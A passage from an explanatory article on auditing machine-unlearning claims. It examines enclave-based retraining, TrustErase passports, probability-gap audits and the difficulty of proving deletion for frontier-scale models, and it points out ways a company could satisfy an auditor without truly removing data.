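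3. After a deletion request, it removes the record's fingerprint and discards every checkpoint that the record influenced. It then retrains from the last clean checkpoint and signs a statement about the new model.
4. When a user queries the model, the enclave can sign the answer to show that it came from the new model.

Few people would check the signature on every answer, so Weng and colleagues add a second enclave that checks each one and reports any failure.

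The enclave had room for only about 94 megabytes of data, so the system keeps the records and checkpoints in ordinary storage. Each carries a code that reveals tampering. For a checkpoint, the code depends on a random number that stays inside the enclave, so the company can't substitute an older checkpoint unnoticed. For 56,073 shopping records and a two-layer model with about 77,000 weights, the extra bookkeeping took up about three megabytes.

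The auditor has to trust Intel, the enclave's program and the chip's resistance to attack. Weng and colleagues assume that the program has no bugs, and they exclude attacks that steal secret keys by observing the chip from outside, for instance through its pattern of memory use. That exclusion matters more in a deletion audit than in many other uses of enclaves, because the company under suspicion has the chip in its own building.

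### Designing a model to be audited

Two projects from 2026 build the evidence into the model or the unlearning method. Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, designed an image classifier that can stop recognising a category at once. The developer keeps the weights of an existing model, *W*, fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on consists of two matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, with a third matrix, *C*, between them:

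adapted weights = *W* + *BCA*.

Hendrix and colleagues call *C* a passport. The developer prepares one for each category that someone might later want removed. Training with the "cat" passport in place pushes the model's predictions away from cats and towards other categories. To make the model forget cats, the developer switches to that passport, without retraining or using the original photos. A second small network can combine passports if several categories must be removed.

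Before releasing the model, the company splits *C* into two factors and multiplies one into *B* and the other into *A*. Users see two ordinary matrices and can't tell which passport they contain. A verification authority that holds the original *A* and *B* can reverse the calculation to recover the passport and compare it with the one registered for cats. It can also check that the released model behaves like a reference version.

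In tests on three collections of small images, TrustErase matched or outperformed other unlearning methods. But the authority verifies only which passport is in use. *W* never changes, and *A* and *B* also learned from the cat photos, because the model still has to recognise cats when it uses the dog passport. A company that kept the other passports could make the model recognise cats again in a moment. TrustErase could help check compliance with an order to suppress a category, but calling the result removal would be misleading.

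Tiwary and colleagues start from the idea that a company owes people evidence of a deletion. They therefore add auditability to the three usual requirements, which are forgetting, retained ability and privacy. Their main measure of auditability compares the probabilities that two models assign to each word of a text and averages the result:

gap = log(probability in the original model) − log(probability in the unlearned model).

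A gap of 2.3 means the unlearned model gives the words about one-tenth the probability that the original model did. A deletion is auditable if the gap is reliably larger for the forget set than for the retain set. Calculating the gap requires access to both models, so the company can do it but an outsider who can query only the unlearned one can't.

The 11 methods that fell short of these requirements were tested on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news and books. On the largest TOFU forget set, for example, a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" failed only on privacy, because its refusals revealed which questions concerned deleted data.

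The remedy has two stages. The first trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the forget set reaches about 6, which makes the words in that set about 400 times less likely, while keeping the gap on the retain set near zero. This extra training creates the evidence but also makes it easier for outsiders to spot the deleted data.

The second stage hides the difference by having the original model draft the answers. If a draft's gap is too large, the system requests another without the rejected content words. If three more drafts fail, it returns the one with the smallest gap.

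On the news part of MUSE, the average AUC for auditability rose from 0.85 to 0.99, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The forget and retain sets shared many names and phrases, so the system also rejected answers it should have allowed.

The evidence comes from the unlearned model, which only helps to reject drafts. The original model still drafts every answer, using everything it learned from the forget set. A company could therefore show an auditor an almost perfect score without removing anything from the weights that produce its answers. The first stage also trains the unlearned model directly on the audit measure, so a high score mainly shows that this training worked.

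Some of the published sample answers illustrate the problem. One question was whether an invented author's works were used in education. The original model's answer included two books used in health courses. The new system's answer left out the titles but still described her works as widely used textbooks. In another case, the original model correctly described an invented geologist as a university teacher, but the new system's answer was that she held no such post. If the geologist were real, she might complain that the company was spreading false information about her.

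The evidence would be more convincing if the company used only the unlearned model, because that model's own weights have changed. As designed, the system might satisfy an order to suppress information, but not one to remove its influence. It also can't run if a regulator has ordered the original model destroyed. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method with published weights, because the gap could help someone extract the data a person wanted deleted.

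### Could a proof cover a frontier model?

The proofs that reveal most about how a company trained its model have worked only on very small ones.

| Evidence | Largest test described here | What an auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed training log | Fewer than 6 million weights, in Suliman and colleagues' study of forgeries | The recorded batches and the allowance for rounding |
| Cryptographic proof, Eisenhofer and colleagues | About 50 weights | The cryptography |
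| Secure hardware, Weng and colleagues | About 77,000 weights | The chip, its manufacturer and the program |
| TrustErase, Hendrix and colleagues | A small image model | The verification authority and the registered passports |
| Probability gap, Tiwary and colleagues | 8 billion weights | That the company supplies the right models and uses the unlearned one |

Eisenhofer and colleagues' largest network took roughly 90,000 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training example. The American frontier laws start at 10²⁶ operations, about 10²¹ times as many. These experiments date from 2022, and newer proof systems may be far faster. But even if proofs had become a billion times faster, and proving time grew in proportion to training operations, proving a run of that size would take about a trillion times 24 minutes, or roughly 45 million years.

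Replay avoids most of this extra calculation, but repeating just 1% of such a run would take 10²⁴ operations. An auditor would probably have to borrow the developer's own chips and would need some assurance that their output had not been falsified.

Secure hardware looks like the most realistic route, because the chip does the training itself with only modest overhead. Google's 2026 trial of a commercial model in an enclave suggests that the technology has moved well beyond Weng and colleagues' prototype, but the trial only ran a finished model and did not train one. Protection for a frontier training run would have to extend across tens of thousands of linked chips, and Weng and colleagues left even specialised AI chips to future work.

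A regulator could ask the company to prove only the unlearning step, which Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest is an option if people trust the original training. This might be feasible for a small adaptation of a large model, such as fine-tuning on a customer's records. The proof would not show whether the same records were already in the base model's training data.

A company also has to make its commitments, start its logs or set up its enclave before training begins. It may therefore be unable to prove which data it used for a model that already exists, even if it is willing to cooperate.

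### Copies outside the proof

A valid proof applies to one particular model. Eisenhofer and colleagues' system doesn't show which model answers customers' questions, so a company could unlearn the data from one model, publish a valid proof and keep selling another. Anyone who checked Weng and colleagues' signed answers would detect this substitution, but they wouldn't detect a second service without signatures, or a copy that the company used only internally.

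Weng and colleagues exclude copied data and models from their analysis, citing the cost of storage. This reason is weak because a trillion-weight model fits on a single drive. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest combining their method with a proof of secure erasure, but that would cover only the devices the auditor tested.

The commitments could still help if an undeclared copy surfaced later. If a whistleblower found a file whose hash matched the company's old commitment, the company could hardly deny that the file was the original model. The regulator would therefore have to keep the commitments after the company had deleted the model.
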